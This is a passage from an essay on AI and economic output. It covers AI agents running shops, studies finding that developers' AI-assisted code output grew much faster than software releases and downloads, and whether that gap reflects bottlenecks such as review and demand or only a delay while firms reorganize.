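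The third group is the hardest to assess. A much more capable agent might work out what people in that part of San Francisco would buy, or see that a different kind of store would do better there. But it would still earn no more than those people were willing to spend there. One of the founders said Luna could do each task in running a store but might lack something more strategic. With sales this low, we can't tell whether the problem is strategy or demand.

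### More code than software

Few firms let an AI run the whole business. Most give AI tools to their employees, so studies of programmers cover far more people than studies of the two shops do. The programmer studies also measure work at several points between the programmer and the customer.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The study counted *pull requests*, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues normally review before accepting. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share the firm later reverted didn't rise.

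The constant share of reverted changes is good evidence that the extra code wasn't mostly junk, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much done. A developer with a target to meet can split one change into two, and the firm has no reason to revert a harmless change that nobody needed. A constant share also means that someone has to find and undo twice as many changes.

Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads didn't rise to match (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity*, September 2026).

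Slow steps other than coding could cause the first gap. If writing code takes 36% of the work behind a release and becomes 2.8 times faster, releases rise by 30%, by the same arithmetic as for waiting. Even instant coding would raise them by only 56%.

Review is one such step. Suppose a team submits 8 changes a day and its reviewers can handle 10. If AI lets the team submit 16, accepted changes rise by only 25%, and the queue grows by 6 a day. The firm that He and colleagues studied evidently got more changes through review, so its reviewers had time to spare, worked faster or checked less carefully.

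Coordination can also get harder, because changes may conflict with one another. Ten changes make 45 pairs that might conflict, while 28 make 378. So 2.8 times as much code can create more than 8 times as many possible conflicts, although most pairs of changes in a large program are unrelated.

Downloads depend partly on customers' time, which doesn't increase when programmers work faster. If 30% more apps compete for the same people's attention, the average app gets fewer downloads. Where most customers choose the same few products, as in Rosen's account of stars, the extra apps may get almost no downloads.

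There are less discouraging explanations. AI may make code longer or encourage people to save their work in smaller steps, so that activity rises faster than real work. Programmers may use the time they save to fix old bugs, which improves a product without producing a new release. They may also write small tools for themselves that they never publish. Downloads also don't measure most of the value of software that runs on websites or inside companies. For example, a bank gains a lot if its payments fail half as often, but this doesn't show up in downloads.

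Benchmark scores keep rising. Epoch AI's November 2026 report *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* found GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Claude Fable 5.2, which had just set a record on an index that combines many benchmarks. A higher score means a model can pass harder tests, but a firm's added benefit depends partly on whether people still have to check the results.

Suppose a firm's new AI model gets 95% of tasks right where the old one got 80%. It makes a quarter as many mistakes, but if nobody can tell in advance which answers are wrong, people still have to check all of them. The firm saves the time spent checking only when the model becomes reliable enough to use unchecked. Usable output could therefore lag behind benchmark scores for years and then jump.

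### A lasting limit or a delay

On one reading, the gap between code and useful software will last because other people cause it. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since they think many of the limits on AI lie outside the system itself. Someone has to be responsible when software fails, users have to agree to change how they work, and customers have to want the product. Better coding does little to meet these requirements. The Stockholm café fits this view, since Mona could get permits and hire staff but couldn't make people want more coffee.

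On the other reading, firms have only started to reorganize. When factories replaced steam engines with electric motors, many at first put one large motor where the engine had been and gained little. The economist Paul David argued in 1990 that the big gains came decades later, after firms redesigned their factories around many small motors. Software firms may likewise still be using AI to speed up one step of a process designed for human programmers. AI can also take over the slow steps, including much of the testing and review. Project Vend supports this reading, since a checklist and better tools helped turn a shop that was losing money into a mostly profitable one in less than a year.

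I think each reading is right about a different part of the gap. Firms can change how they review and coordinate work, and they have a strong reason to. So the gap between coding and releases will probably shrink, though more slowly in fields such as medicine and aviation, where regulators also have to approve changes. The gap between releases and downloads depends on how much software people want, which a firm can't change by reorganizing. That gap could shrink only if the new products were much better than the old ones, or if AI agents became large users of software.

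The two studies can't settle this, because both look back at models that firms have since replaced or soon will. A year of release data may cover several generations of AI. The results also depend on who chose to use AI. Firms tend to start where they expect it to help most, so the early gains are larger than a typical firm would get. A firm confident enough to order a doubling of output may also have had unusually good tests or a large backlog.

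A more revealing study would follow the same firms for several years and measure how many releases they get from a given amount of coding. If the gap is a delay, that number should recover as firms reorganize, starting with those that adopted AI earliest. If it keeps falling while the models improve, something other than coding is holding the firms back.
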